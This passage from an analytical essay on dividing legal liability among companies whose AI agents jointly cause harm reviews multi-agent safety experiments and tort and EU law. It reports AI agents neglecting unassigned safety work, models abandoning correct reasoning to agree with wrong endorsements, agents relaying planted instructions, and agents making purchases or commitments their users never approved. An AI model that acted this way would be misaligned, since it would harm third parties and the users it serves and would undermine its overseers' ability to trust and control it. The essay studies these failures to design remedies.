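Appointing a safety lead helped more than any other single measure. The manager made one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any file. This raised the average score by 26 points across the five models, slightly more than the 24 points gained by replacing the team with one agent. Having the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work added 15 points on its own, mostly by making agents more cautious rather than by making them test more. The lead and the document together added 32 points.

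For Mythos Preview, the lead added 79 points and the combination added 84. The score cannot exceed 100, so the ordinary Mythos Preview teams caught at most 16 per cent of sepsis cases on average. A perfect program could catch 50 per cent within the budget, so those teams had probably delivered a faulty program rather than deliberately put cost first.

The lead closed only about two thirds of the gap for Opus 4.7 and did nothing for Opus 4.1, which had little gap to close. Raising the safety score meant catching more cases, which generally required treating more patients. A program that treated everybody would score 100 on safety but fail the budget completely.

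Several other measures did not reliably help:

- reviewers who had to approve each coder's work, whether they were separate agents, the other coders or the manager;
- the same kinds of review with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system;
- telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole;
- requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager.

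A group chat helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 somewhat.

Making every coder responsible failed even though those coders were also told to fix any safety problem they saw, whichever part of the program it came from. Permission to act was therefore not enough, and naming one agent seems to have made the difference. Diekmann's volunteers faced a similar problem, which they could solve by agreeing in advance who would act.

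### A weaker result on news recommendations

The second programming task was to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. Articles containing misinformation attracted more views, so popularity conflicted with accuracy. The gap between teams and single agents was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models.

Here the safety lead alone added 1.5 points on average, too little to distinguish from chance. The lead and the document together added 8.5 points, while replacing the team with one agent added 12. Testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 16 per cent of the gap, but that share was not statistically significant either.

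One reason may be that agents rarely noticed this kind of harm. In ordinary teams, an agent observed the misinformation problem in about 7 per cent of runs, compared with 27 per cent for missed sepsis cases. A lead can make sure an agent looks, but this helps less if that agent does not recognise what it sees as a problem.

Results were more encouraging in the consulting tasks, where an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command brought Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's ethics score. Adding a safety document helped further. Most of the other models had smaller gaps between team and single-agent scores to begin with. All the models were Anthropic's, so it is unclear how well such a lead would work with other developers' agents.

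### Agreeing with colleagues who are wrong

Review may also add little because some models defer to one another. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models problems and a wrong answer that other AI "auditors" had supposedly endorsed. The auditors were simulated, so the models responded only to text about them.

With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from at least 98 per cent to 43, 23 and 9 per cent on three sets of problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell as low as 59 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's held up even with five auditors. In one set of runs, the model's written reasoning was valid 68 per cent of the time but its final answer was correct in only 23 per cent of cases, so it often worked out the right answer and then abandoned it. Reversing the order of two auditors raised accuracy from 37 to 61 per cent in one case, and auditors from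 the model's own family lowered accuracy more than a mixed group did.

Shehata and Li relate this to the bystander effect, but treat diffusion of responsibility and conformity to a majority as inseparable in their design. Conformity seems the better description, since the models had a wrong answer to agree with and no safety task to leave to others. The results are still relevant to shared constraints, because if a second company's agent can see that the first has approved a document, its approval may be worth much less than an independent check.

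### Neglected work and missing liability are different problems

The team experiments support the claim that agents can neglect safety work that nobody has assigned them. They provide little evidence on whether companies underspend on safety because they escape liability. The coders had nothing to gain by skipping a test. Nobody could sue them, and they all worked for the same owner, so neither poor tracing nor small shares of the loss can explain what they did. Holmström's theorem doesn't explain their behavior either, because it concerns members who bear the burden of their own effort.

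The remedies also depend on whether one company runs all the agents. A company that does can appoint a safety lead itself, and liability matters mainly because it gives the company a reason to do so. When the agents belong to ten companies, no common manager can appoint one, and no deployer is likely to let a competitor's agent rewrite its own agents.

The scripted game is closer to the companies' problem because it varies only an agent's share of the benefit. But its payoffs were just numbers in a prompt. To learn about companies, researchers would need to study the people who set safety budgets, with real money at stake, and vary the chance of being traced separately from the share owed.

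A laboratory experiment could put participants in the position of the ten deployers. The model predicts that raising the attribution probability from 0.25 to 0.5 would make every deployer comply if a traced deployer owes the whole loss, but would change nothing if it owes a tenth. If most participants complied even when the probability was 0.25 and they owed only a tenth of the loss, something other than expected damages must be motivating them. But students playing for small sums may not behave like companies facing a $200,000 bill.

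A field study would need a change in tracing that affected some companies but not similar ones, such as a logging requirement in one agent marketplace. It would also need a measure of care that does not depend on reported incidents, because better tracing makes more incidents visible even if companies become safer. With a marketplace's permission, researchers could send harmless planted instructions through the network and record which companies' agents pass them on. They would also have to record what each company spent on prevention, since an agent may follow a constraint because of how its developer trained it, regardless of what its deployer did.

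If a model checks instructions without extra work by the deployer, following the rule might cost the deployer less than the $12,500 a year it saves in damages. But the deployer also chooses the model, and if one that skips the checks is faster or cheaper to run, a deployer facing weak liability has little reason to choose one that does them.

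## How does present law divide a harm that several parties' agents produced?

The calculations so far have treated a deployer's share of the loss as given. Courts set that share, mostly by rules they developed long before companies had AI agents. The same rules affect the attribution probability, because they determine how much a victim must prove before a company has to pay.

### One loss and three companies

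Suppose a conference organiser asks company X's agent to find rooms for an event. X's agent delegates the search to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's booking agent to hold rooms. Z's agent tries new dates whenever a request goes unconfirmed for a minute. Y's agent confirms nothing until X's agent approves, and X's agent compares every offer before approving any. Overnight, the three agents fill a small guesthouse's summer calendar with free provisional bookings. The owner turns real guests away and loses $90,000. Nobody promised to pay for a provisional booking, so she has no contract to enforce.

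To win an American negligence claim against one of the companies, she would have to show that it owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a foreseeable loss. However, the American Law Institute's 2020 restatement of the law on economic harm recognises no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss by accident. The rule has exceptions, but it could defeat her claim even if she had a perfect record of what the agents did.

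She would also struggle to show that anyone was careless, because retrying a request, waiting for approval and comparing offers are all sensible for an agent. Her best argument is that one of the companies should have foreseen the combination and capped the number of rooms its agent could hold. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a proposal that courts ask only whether failures of a general kind were foreseeable. Yao accepts that this would help establish some duty of care, but argues that it would not settle how to divide fault among several parties.

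A product liability claim raises the same difficulty. Under the American component parts doctrine, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable merely because someone else built it into a dangerous product. The assembler may be liable, but Srinivasan points out that here the agents did the assembling while running. A court would have to decide whether X's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never chose.

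The law on contractors could even shift liability down the chain. A client who sets a goal and leaves the method to an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. Yao applies this rule to a user who gives an agent a broad instruction. That seems a fair result for the conference organiser. But if courts also applied the rule between companies, X could blame Y and Y could blame Z, and a company could reduce its liability by delegating the riskiest step. The rule has exceptions, such as when the client chose the contractor carelessly.

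### Joint liability and proportional fault

Suppose the owner does prove that all three companies were careless, and the court assigns 50 per cent of the fault to X, 30 per cent to Y and 20 per cent to Z, which by then has gone out of business.

Under joint and several liability, the owner can collect the whole $90,000 from X. X can then seek contribution, which means making the other wrongdoers repay their shares. X gets $27,000 from Y and nothing from Z, so it bears $63,000, though some courts would split Z's share between X and Y. Under proportional fault, each company owes only its own percentage, so the owner collects $72,000 and bears Z's share herself. The rule varies by American state. California has kept joint and several liability for economic losses like hers, but voters abolished it for pain and suffering in 1986.

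Under joint liability, a company's share depends on how easily a victim can trace the others. In the example of ten deployers and a $100 million loss, suppose investigators have a one-in-four chance of tracing each deployer, independently of the others, and those traced split the whole loss equally. A traced deployer then owes 38 per cent of the loss on average, instead of 10 per cent. If deployers are liable whether or not they complied, compliance saves each of them about $47,000 a year, up from $12,500 under proportional shares but still far below the $200,000 cost. Better tracing could raise the saving only to $50,000, because the deployers together never pay more than the loss.

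Under a fault rule, where a deployer that complied owes nothing, the effect is much larger. A deployer that lapses alone expects to pay $375,000 a year, and if all ten lapse, each expects to pay about $566,000. Both amounts exceed the cost of compliance, so a deployer would save money by complying in either case. The tipping problem disappears from the earlier fault-rule example, in which investigators identified either all the careless deployers or none, and each additional lapse made the next one cheaper. Each additional lapse now makes the next one more expensive, because it raises the chance of an incident and a traced deployer may have few others to share the bill with.

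This is the most encouraging result for ordinary tort law in the example, but it depends on three conditions. If one missing log hides all ten deployers at once, the expected bill falls back to $150,000 and they stop complying. The bill also falls to $150,000 if no deployer can pay more than $10 million. Finally, the court has to be able to tell who complied.

### When nobody can tell who did it

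Courts normally hold parties jointly liable only if the victim can show that each contributed to the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in Charles Summers's direction and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show which hunter had fired it. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so the court held both liable.

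This rule is attractive for harms involving agents because it changes what the victim has to prove. If a planted instruction could have come through any of several careless deployers, she would need to show which of them had failed to check instructions, but not whose agent passed on the one that hurt her. The failure to check is often easier to establish. Once a deployer is shown to be careless, its attribution probability rises to nearly 1. If all ten lapsed and split the loss, each would expect to pay $600,000 a year, which it could avoid by complying.

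Courts may hesitate to go so far. Each hunter had about an even chance of having hit Summers, whereas each of ten equally careless deployers has a one-in-ten chance of having caused the harm. Both hunters were also before the court, so it could be sure that the person responsible was among those paying. The rule wouldn't help the guesthouse owner, who knows that all three agents contributed but can't prove that any company was careless.

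The California court faced a larger group in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell said it had given her cancer. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The court refused to extend *Summers* because only five manufacturers remained in the case, and perhaps none of them was responsible. It created market-share liability instead. If the plaintiff sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would owe the same share of the damages as it had of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. In 1988 the court confirmed that a company owes no more than that share.

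Dividing liability by market share made sense for DES because the companies used the same formula. A company that sold 10 per cent of the pills had probably caused about 10 per cent of the injuries, so over many lawsuits it would pay for roughly the harm it did. Agents are much less alike. Two can run on the same model and still differ in their instructions, permissions and tools, so one that sends 10 per cent of the messages may cause almost none of the harm or most of it. Charging by market share would then make careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones. The closest match to DES would be many deployers running the same unmodified agent, with each deployer's share of messages taking the place of market share.

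The table compares the rules for one of ten deployers when the other nine lapse. Compliance has to save at least $200,000 a year to be worthwhile.

| Rule | Attribution probability | Share a traced deployer bears | Saving if liable regardless of care | Saving if care is a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 0.25 | A tenth | $12,500 | $150,000 |
| Joint and several, with contribution | 0.25, each traced independently | 38 per cent on average | $47,000 | $566,000 |
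| Shifted burden, as in *Summers* | Nearly 1 if shown to be careless | A tenth after contribution | – | $600,000 |
| Market share, as in *Sindell* | Nearly 1 if the company is known to be in the market | A tenth | $50,000 | – |

As in the earlier fault-rule example, the last column assumes that careless deployers pay even for incidents that would have happened anyway.

### What California's AB 316 changes

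California Civil Code section 1714.46, better known as AB 316, took effect in January 2026. It bars any defendant that developed, modified or used AI alleged to have caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. X therefore cannot answer the guesthouse owner by saying that its agent made its own decision.

Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, the law does not specify which company loses this defence. As the law is worded, all three seem to lose it if the owner alleges that all three agents caused her loss. The more serious gap is that AB 316 does not divide the damages among the companies. It expressly lets a defendant dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault, so X may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the flood of bookings, or that Z should have limited its agent's retries. In the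 model, AB 316 may slightly raise the attribution probability by removing one way for a traced company to avoid liability, but it does not change each company's share.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive applies to products marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date.)

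The guesthouse owner would get nothing under the directive, because it excludes purely financial loss. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but it excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. If the flood of requests had corrupted her computer's files, she could claim for her family photographs but not for her booking records. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. Many of the harms that trading and purchasing agents are likely to cause therefore fall outside the directive, although national law may still cover them.

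For the harms it covers, the directive partly solves the problem of components that work well alone but cause harm together. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with it. An agent that works well alone could therefore be defective because of how it responds to other companies' agents. But the effects must be foreseeable, which is hardest to show for the strangest interactions.

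Liability falls mainly on manufacturers, which here means developers. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use or sells one under its own name, but not if it only runs an agent it bought. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it agreed to connect to its product. Under the directive's preamble, making a connection technically possible or not forbidding it does not by itself count as agreement. So if X's agent found Y's while running, X's developer would probably not be liable for a defect in Y's agent.

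When several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect all of it from any one of them, and that company can seek repayment from the others. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the victim, so a developer is still liable if a hacker exploits a flaw in its agent.

The rules on evidence are probably the most useful part for harms involving several agents. Once a victim has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and may require it to compile new documents. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, such as a legal duty to keep logs. If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the victim need only show that a defect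 or causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions, but together they should raise the attribution probability considerably.

A victim still needs to know whom to sue, and the directive requires disclosure only from the parties to the case. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), Germany's new law also lets courts order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers. Someone suing X could use this to obtain Y's and Z's logs. But third parties may withhold trade secrets, and if they refuse to disclose, the court does not presume that the product was defective.

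### Uneven national law

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many have been slow. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and five with no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated a week later, counts only Hungary and Croatia, but it leaves out Germany, and Reed Smith gives the number of the Lithuanian act. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so victims in a country that is late will depend largely on its older law.

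The national versions may also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive" difficulty, which would make it easier for victims to benefit from a presumption. It is unclear whether the directive allows this, because it generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who sue for carelessness. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have given them rights to evidence about high-risk AI systems and a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI output, or lack of output, behind the harm. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). That leaves fault claims over AI mostly to national law.

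Italy has since adopted something similar. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* (2026) describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets courts order a defendant or a third party to hand over an AI system's logs. If the EU's AI Act was breached, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm. The decree covers damages claims generally, not only those for losses listed in the product directive. But a third party that refuses to hand over its logs faces a fine of at most €10,000, so a company that expected the logs to cost it millions would rather pay the fine.

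### How contracts move the loss

Companies can agree among themselves who ultimately pays. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another party's losses. If Y has promised to indemnify X, the guesthouse owner may still collect $90,000 from X, but X can then recover all of it from Y. X then bears none of the loss and has no reason to stop its agent from leaving rooms on hold, even though the court put half the fault on X. A cap on liability limits how much of a loss one company can pass on to another. Software suppliers commonly limit what they owe a customer to roughly a year's fees, so if Y pays Z $2,000 a year, that may be all Y can recover from Z under their contract.

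None of this binds the owner, who signed nothing. The EU directive also forbids contracts that limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. But it lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose software it uses. The victim can still sue the software company directly, but if she sues the manufacturer instead, the company that wrote the faulty component may pay nothing.

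Shifting the loss can improve safety if it falls on a party that can act to reduce it. Suppose tracing is perfect and one of the ten deployers agrees to reimburse the other nine. Each deployer's compliance is then worth $500,000 a year to the reimbursing company and costs $200,000, so that company could profitably pay the others to comply and inspect their agents. Its role would be much like that of Holmstrom's outside owner. With an attribution probability of 0.25, it would not pay them, for the same reason that a company running all ten agents would lapse.

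In practice, the loss may fall on the company with the least bargaining power, which may also have the least money. When agents find each other while running, their companies may have no negotiated contract. X might never have heard of Z, and would then have no indemnity from Z and no right to inspect Z's agent.

### Would better records be enough?

Yao argues that the problem is "diagnostic rather than doctrinal". On this view, courts already know how to divide responsibility among people who act together, and need only a method for working out what happened between a person and an AI agent. The method depends on a complete, timestamped log. A court would pick out the harmful step and check four things in the log:

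- whether a person had set an overall goal;
- whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connected that goal to the harmful step;
- whether the step was within the agent's permissions;
- whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, for instance by affecting outsiders, without anyone's confirmation.

In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The sponsorship served his goal, but he never approved it. Yao would therefore look first to the developer, tool provider or deployer that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to spend, he might share the blame. If the company that controlled the logs failed to keep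 them, Yao would let courts shift the burden of proof to that company.

Srinivasan replies, in effect, that such frameworks assume one person directs one agent from a known developer, but in a chain of agents no person chose the combination. Yao concedes that delegation between agents will complicate the evidence.

Both want better logs, and the guesthouse case helps show where they would still differ if the logs were complete. The owner could then show exactly how the three agents filled her calendar. Yao's questions would identify the bookings as a high-risk step, since they affected an outsider and nobody confirmed them, but would not settle whether X, Y or Z should have required confirmation. The common-law rule on people who act in concert, which Yao calls the most direct anchor, also fits poorly. It mostly requires a common design or knowing help with somebody else's wrongdoing, and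 these companies did not know that their agents were working together.

Yao's view is therefore convincing for cases like Davos, where a log can show that one agent overstepped. Srinivasan's is more convincing for interaction harms, although a new formula for dividing the loss may not be the most urgent need. Courts can already divide fault by percentages once they know who was at fault. In the guesthouse case, they lack a standard of care for agents that deal with other agents. If a regulator or an industry standard had barred booking agents from holding more than five rooms without confirmation, the owner could have argued that Z breached the rule, and perhaps that Y did too by relying on an agent with no such limit. A safety constraint written before the harm occurs can thus make an interaction harm look much more like an ordinary case of carelessness.

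## Would strict liability for deployers restore the incentive?

The guesthouse owner's hardest task was proving that some company had been careless. Under strict liability for deployers, the owner would not have to prove this, and whoever deployed the agent would pay for the harm.

### The case for charging deployers

Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that courts applying strict liability only have to measure the harm, while courts applying a fault rule must also work out how much care was worth taking and how much the injurer took. That is difficult when there is no agreed standard for careful use of an agent. Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and a deployer's equivalent might be how attentively its staff read the agent's logs.

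The deployer is often easy to find, at least when its agent deals with the victim directly. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The claim was for negligence, not strict liability, but the passenger never had to find out who had built the chatbot.

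The best-known argument for strict liability comes from Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A fault rule affects how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do. A driver who always takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so he ignores them when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability he has to take them into account. In a competitive business the effect works through prices. Taxi drivers who must pay for accidents raise their fares, and people take fewer rides.

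Even if all ten deployers keep the rule against passing on unverified instructions, the $100 million incident still has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and under a fault rule no deployer pays for it. Under strict liability with perfect tracing, each deployer would expect to pay $100,000 a year and would stop running an agent that earned less than that. If investigators trace each deployer only one time in four, the expected payment falls to $25,000, so poor tracing weakens this effect too.

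Deployers that have to pay for losses can also press developers for safer models. The developer whose model runs six of the ten agents could cut the yearly risk by three percentage points by spending $600,000 a year on training. If a traced deployer owes a tenth of the loss, the training would save each of the six customers $75,000 a year, so together they would pay up to $450,000 a year for it. They would cover the full $600,000 if investigators could trace incidents to deployers one time in three. Nobody would need to show that the model was at fault, which is the hardest part of charging a developer directly.

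But the customers would have to act together. Each customer saves only $12,500 a year from its own switch to the safer model, so it would rather let the others pay. Small businesses that buy on standard terms may have no chance to negotiate.

### Proving who caused the harm

A strictly liable deployer still pays only if somebody shows that its agent caused the incident. The one-in-four chance in the ten-deployer example is the chance of tracing the incident to the agent. It already leaves out the difficulty of proving carelessness, so strict liability doesn't change it. Compliance still saves the deployer $12,500 a year and costs $200,000.

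A deployer's liability could even be zero. As Shavell explains, courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if there is a more than 50 per cent chance that the defendant caused the harm. If the evidence shows only that one of ten similar agents passed on the planted instruction, each deployer is 10 per cent likely to be responsible, so none of them pays.

Courts have sometimes charged each defendant in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the harm, as in the market-share cases. Shavell shows that this can give the right incentive if the court's estimate of that likelihood reflects the care each defendant took. Charging each of the ten deployers a flat tenth would ignore differences in care. To account for them, the court would have to investigate how much care each deployer took, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

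Joint and several liability would help victims collect damages, but even with perfect tracing it would raise the saving to only $50,000 a year, because each deployer would still bear a tenth of the loss on average.

It is also unclear whether strict liability would make the legal system cheaper to run. Shavell expects more lawsuits, because victims can sue careful injurers too, but a lower cost per case, because nobody has to argue about negligence. When several companies' agents are involved, though, arguing about causation may well account for most of the cost.

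### Multiplying the damages

If most deployers escape liability, courts could charge the rest more. Applying the multiplier of four to the whole $100 million loss would make each traced deployer owe $400 million. The last column of the table shows a side effect.

| Bill for each traced deployer | Yearly saving from compliance | Yearly damages each deployer expects if all ten comply |
|---|---|---|
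| $10 million | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| $40 million | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| $160 million | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| $400 million | $500,000 | $1 million |

No single bill gives deployers the right incentive both to comply and to decide whether to run an agent at all. Compliance becomes worthwhile for a deployer when the bill reaches $160 million, and at $400 million it is worth as much to the deployer as to society. But when everyone complies, the remaining expected loss is only $1 million a year, or $100,000 per deployer. A $40 million bill would make deployers pay for exactly that loss, but is too small to make them comply. A $400 million bill would charge them ten times the remaining loss, and some would withdraw agents that were worth running.

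American courts would also struggle to award such sums. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process. A $160 million bill would include punitive damages of 15 times the deployer's $10 million share of the compensation, and a $400 million bill would include 39 times that share. The multiples would be much lower if the court compared the punitive damages with the victims' whole loss.

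Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, writes that the U.S. Supreme Court has all but rejected deterrence as the basis for punitive damages and increasingly emphasizes retribution, although states can still pursue deterrence to some extent. But Polinsky and Shavell doubt that punitive damages punish companies effectively, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees at fault.

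Juries may not apply the formula correctly either. *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* reports an experiment in which 353 people eligible for jury service applied such formulas to a series of cases. Few reached the right figure, and people abandoned the formula when the plaintiff's lawyer or press coverage of similar awards suggested a number. A jury would also need to know the chance that the harm would be traced to the responsible party. For harms that cross company lines, rough estimates of that chance run from 0.14 to 0.30, which would put the multiplier between about three and seven.

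### Deployers that cannot pay

A deployer with $20 million in assets cannot pay $160 million. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000, for example, responds the same way to a $100,000 judgment as to a $30,000 one. Compliance therefore saves the deployer at most $25,000 a year (0.005 × 0.25 × $20 million), whether a court would order it to pay $100 million or $400 million.

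In Shavell's model, strictly liable injurers with very few assets take no care, and above that level they take more care the more assets they have. Limited assets also distort the decision whether to take part in a risky activity. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers that cannot pay from "disappearing defendants", which nobody catches. Multiplying damages can make up for the chance that a defendant disappears, but it has no effect on a company that would already lose everything. Raising the multiplier also puts more companies in that position.

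There is some evidence that companies organize themselves so that they cannot be made to pay damages. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. They inferred this statistically, not from companies' stated motives. When the United States was about to remove effective limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, the Wall Street Journal reported that at least one oil company had begun to transfer title to some of its oil to other entities. A deployer could do something similar cheaply by putting each agent in a subsidiary that owns little more than a software licence.

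The law could exclude companies that could not pay damages. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that asset requirements may improve care and decisions about whether to take part, but may also keep out parties that should be allowed in. For strict liability to make compliance worthwhile, each of the ten deployers would need $160 million in assets, a requirement that would exclude almost every small business.

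In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make it subject to strict liability. He would also allow punitive damages without malice or recklessness. The worst accidents could be too large for any company to pay for, so Weil wants courts to charge for that risk in smaller cases, while the company can still pay.

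Suppose the same lapses also cause $1 million incidents, ten times as often as the $100 million one. Each deployer's compliance would then lower the yearly chance of a small incident by five percentage points. If investigators can trace a deployer one time in four, damages of $16 million per small incident would make compliance worth its cost, and a company with $20 million could afford to pay them once. But the punitive part would be 15 times the loss, so Weil's approach might exceed the Supreme Court's limit. The approach also depends on small incidents having the same causes as large ones.

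### Deployer or developer?

Haykel would put more of the liability on developers, on the principle that it should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Developers control an agent's design, training data and safety protocols, while users usually lack the expertise to judge them. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior similarly thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

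Developers do seem to know more about their agents than deployers do. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite OpenAI's safeguards against unauthorised purchases. A business that had bought such an agent could hardly have predicted this failure.

Control is more evenly divided between developers and deployers. Shavell points out that the idea of a cheapest avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. A developer can train a model to distrust planted instructions, but it usually can't stop a deployer from giving the agent access to the company's bank account. If both need to act to prevent an accident, holding only the developer liable leaves the deployer free to be careless.

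The leading developers have more money than most businesses that use their models, so they are less likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. However, Trout notes that the prospect of a government bailout can limit a company's expected losses just as bankruptcy does. A very large developer has more reason to expect a bailout than a small deployer.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the strongest reason to keep deployers liable. The deployer chooses the model and decides what it can do. The developer may have no contract with the deployer, cannot recall the model and may not know who has removed its safeguards. If only developers were liable, a victim might have to pursue a distant company with few assets, and developers might stop publishing models that are mostly used safely.

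Holding both the deployer and the developer liable seems better than choosing one. Victims could claim from the deployer, which could then recover from the developer if the model was at fault. The European Parliament proposed something close to this in October 2020. Its draft regulation would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, and "operators" could include companies that provided continuing technical support as well as those that ran the systems.

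A serious weakness of the proposal, however, was that it capped total compensation for one operation of a system at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage. Under the €2 million cap, compliance would save one of the ten deployers at most €10,000 a year, even with perfect tracing. The European Commission did not adopt the plan, and its own 2022 proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, covered fault-based claims.

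American courts are unlikely to introduce strict liability themselves. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in August 2026 that under current law they probably would not impose it on AI makers, at least if they regarded AI as socially useful. Courts also generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that the second requirement is a mistake. That requirement becomes harder to meet as more businesses use agents, even though the total harm may be growing.

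### Making the breach the test

Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. A written safety constraint would supply the missing standard of care, so a court could simply ask whether the deployer's agent had checked its instructions before passing them on.

Haykel proposes a version of this for developers. If a victim shows that an injury resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume the developer liable unless the developer could prove otherwise. A similar presumption could apply to deployers that break a shared constraint.

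How much this improves on strict liability depends on how well courts can tell who complied. Suppose the other nine deployers lapse, investigators trace each deployer one time in four, and a liable deployer owes $10 million. Let f be the chance that a court finds a traced deployer in breach when it did break the rule, and e the chance that it makes the same finding by mistake about one that complied. Compliance then saves

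$150,000 × f − $137,500 × e

a year. Under strict liability the deployer pays either way, which is the same as setting both f and e to 1, and the saving is $12,500. A court that made no mistakes would raise the saving to $150,000. If it recognised only half of the breaches and wrongly blamed a tenth of the careful deployers, the saving would still be about $61,000. With no wrongful findings, the fault rule does as well as strict liability if victims can prove just one breach in twelve.

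Even $150,000 is less than the cost of compliance, so better tracing or a larger share of the loss is still necessary. But courts can more safely relax the proof of causation under a fault rule. Shavell observes that making careless injurers pay for harm they did not cause need not lead anyone to take too much care, because injurers can avoid liability by taking proper care. Under strict liability, the same policy could drive careful companies out of the activity. The argument is weaker if courts often misjudge who complied, which is another reason to write the constraint clearly.

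Shavell's 1986 paper showed that a fault rule also works better than strict liability against companies with few assets. The table gives the yearly saving from compliance if a deployer that investigators trace owes the full $100 million, or all its assets if they are worth less, and cannot recover anything from the other deployers.

| Deployer's assets | Strict liability | Fault rule, other nine comply | Fault rule, other nine lapse |
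|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $6,250 | $18,750 | $75,000 |
| $20 million | $25,000 | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| $60 million | $75,000 | $225,000 | $900,000 |
| $100 million or more | $125,000 | $375,000 | $1.5 million |

Under the fault rule, complying saves a deployer money only if it has at least about $13 million to lose when the other nine lapse, or about $53 million when they comply. The threshold is higher when the others comply because incidents are rarer, so a lapse is less likely to cost the deployer anything. A small company in a careful network therefore still has a reason to free-ride.

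MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that Shavell's analysis treats care as having a non-monetary cost. If care costs money instead, a deployer that spends on it has less left for victims to take, which makes care slightly cheaper for a company that expects to lose everything. The effect is tiny here, adding less than $3,000 a year to what a strictly liable deployer with $20 million saves by complying when the other nine lapse.

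Strict liability still has the advantages of making deployers consider how much they use their agents and rewarding precautions that nobody thought to write into the constraint. A combined rule could keep some of both advantages. Every traced deployer would owe a tenth of the loss, while one that broke the constraint would owe all of it. If the other nine complied, compliance would save a deployer $350,000 a year, well above its cost. A deployer with only $20 million, however, would save just $50,000, so it would still break the constraint.

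## What would safety bonds add?

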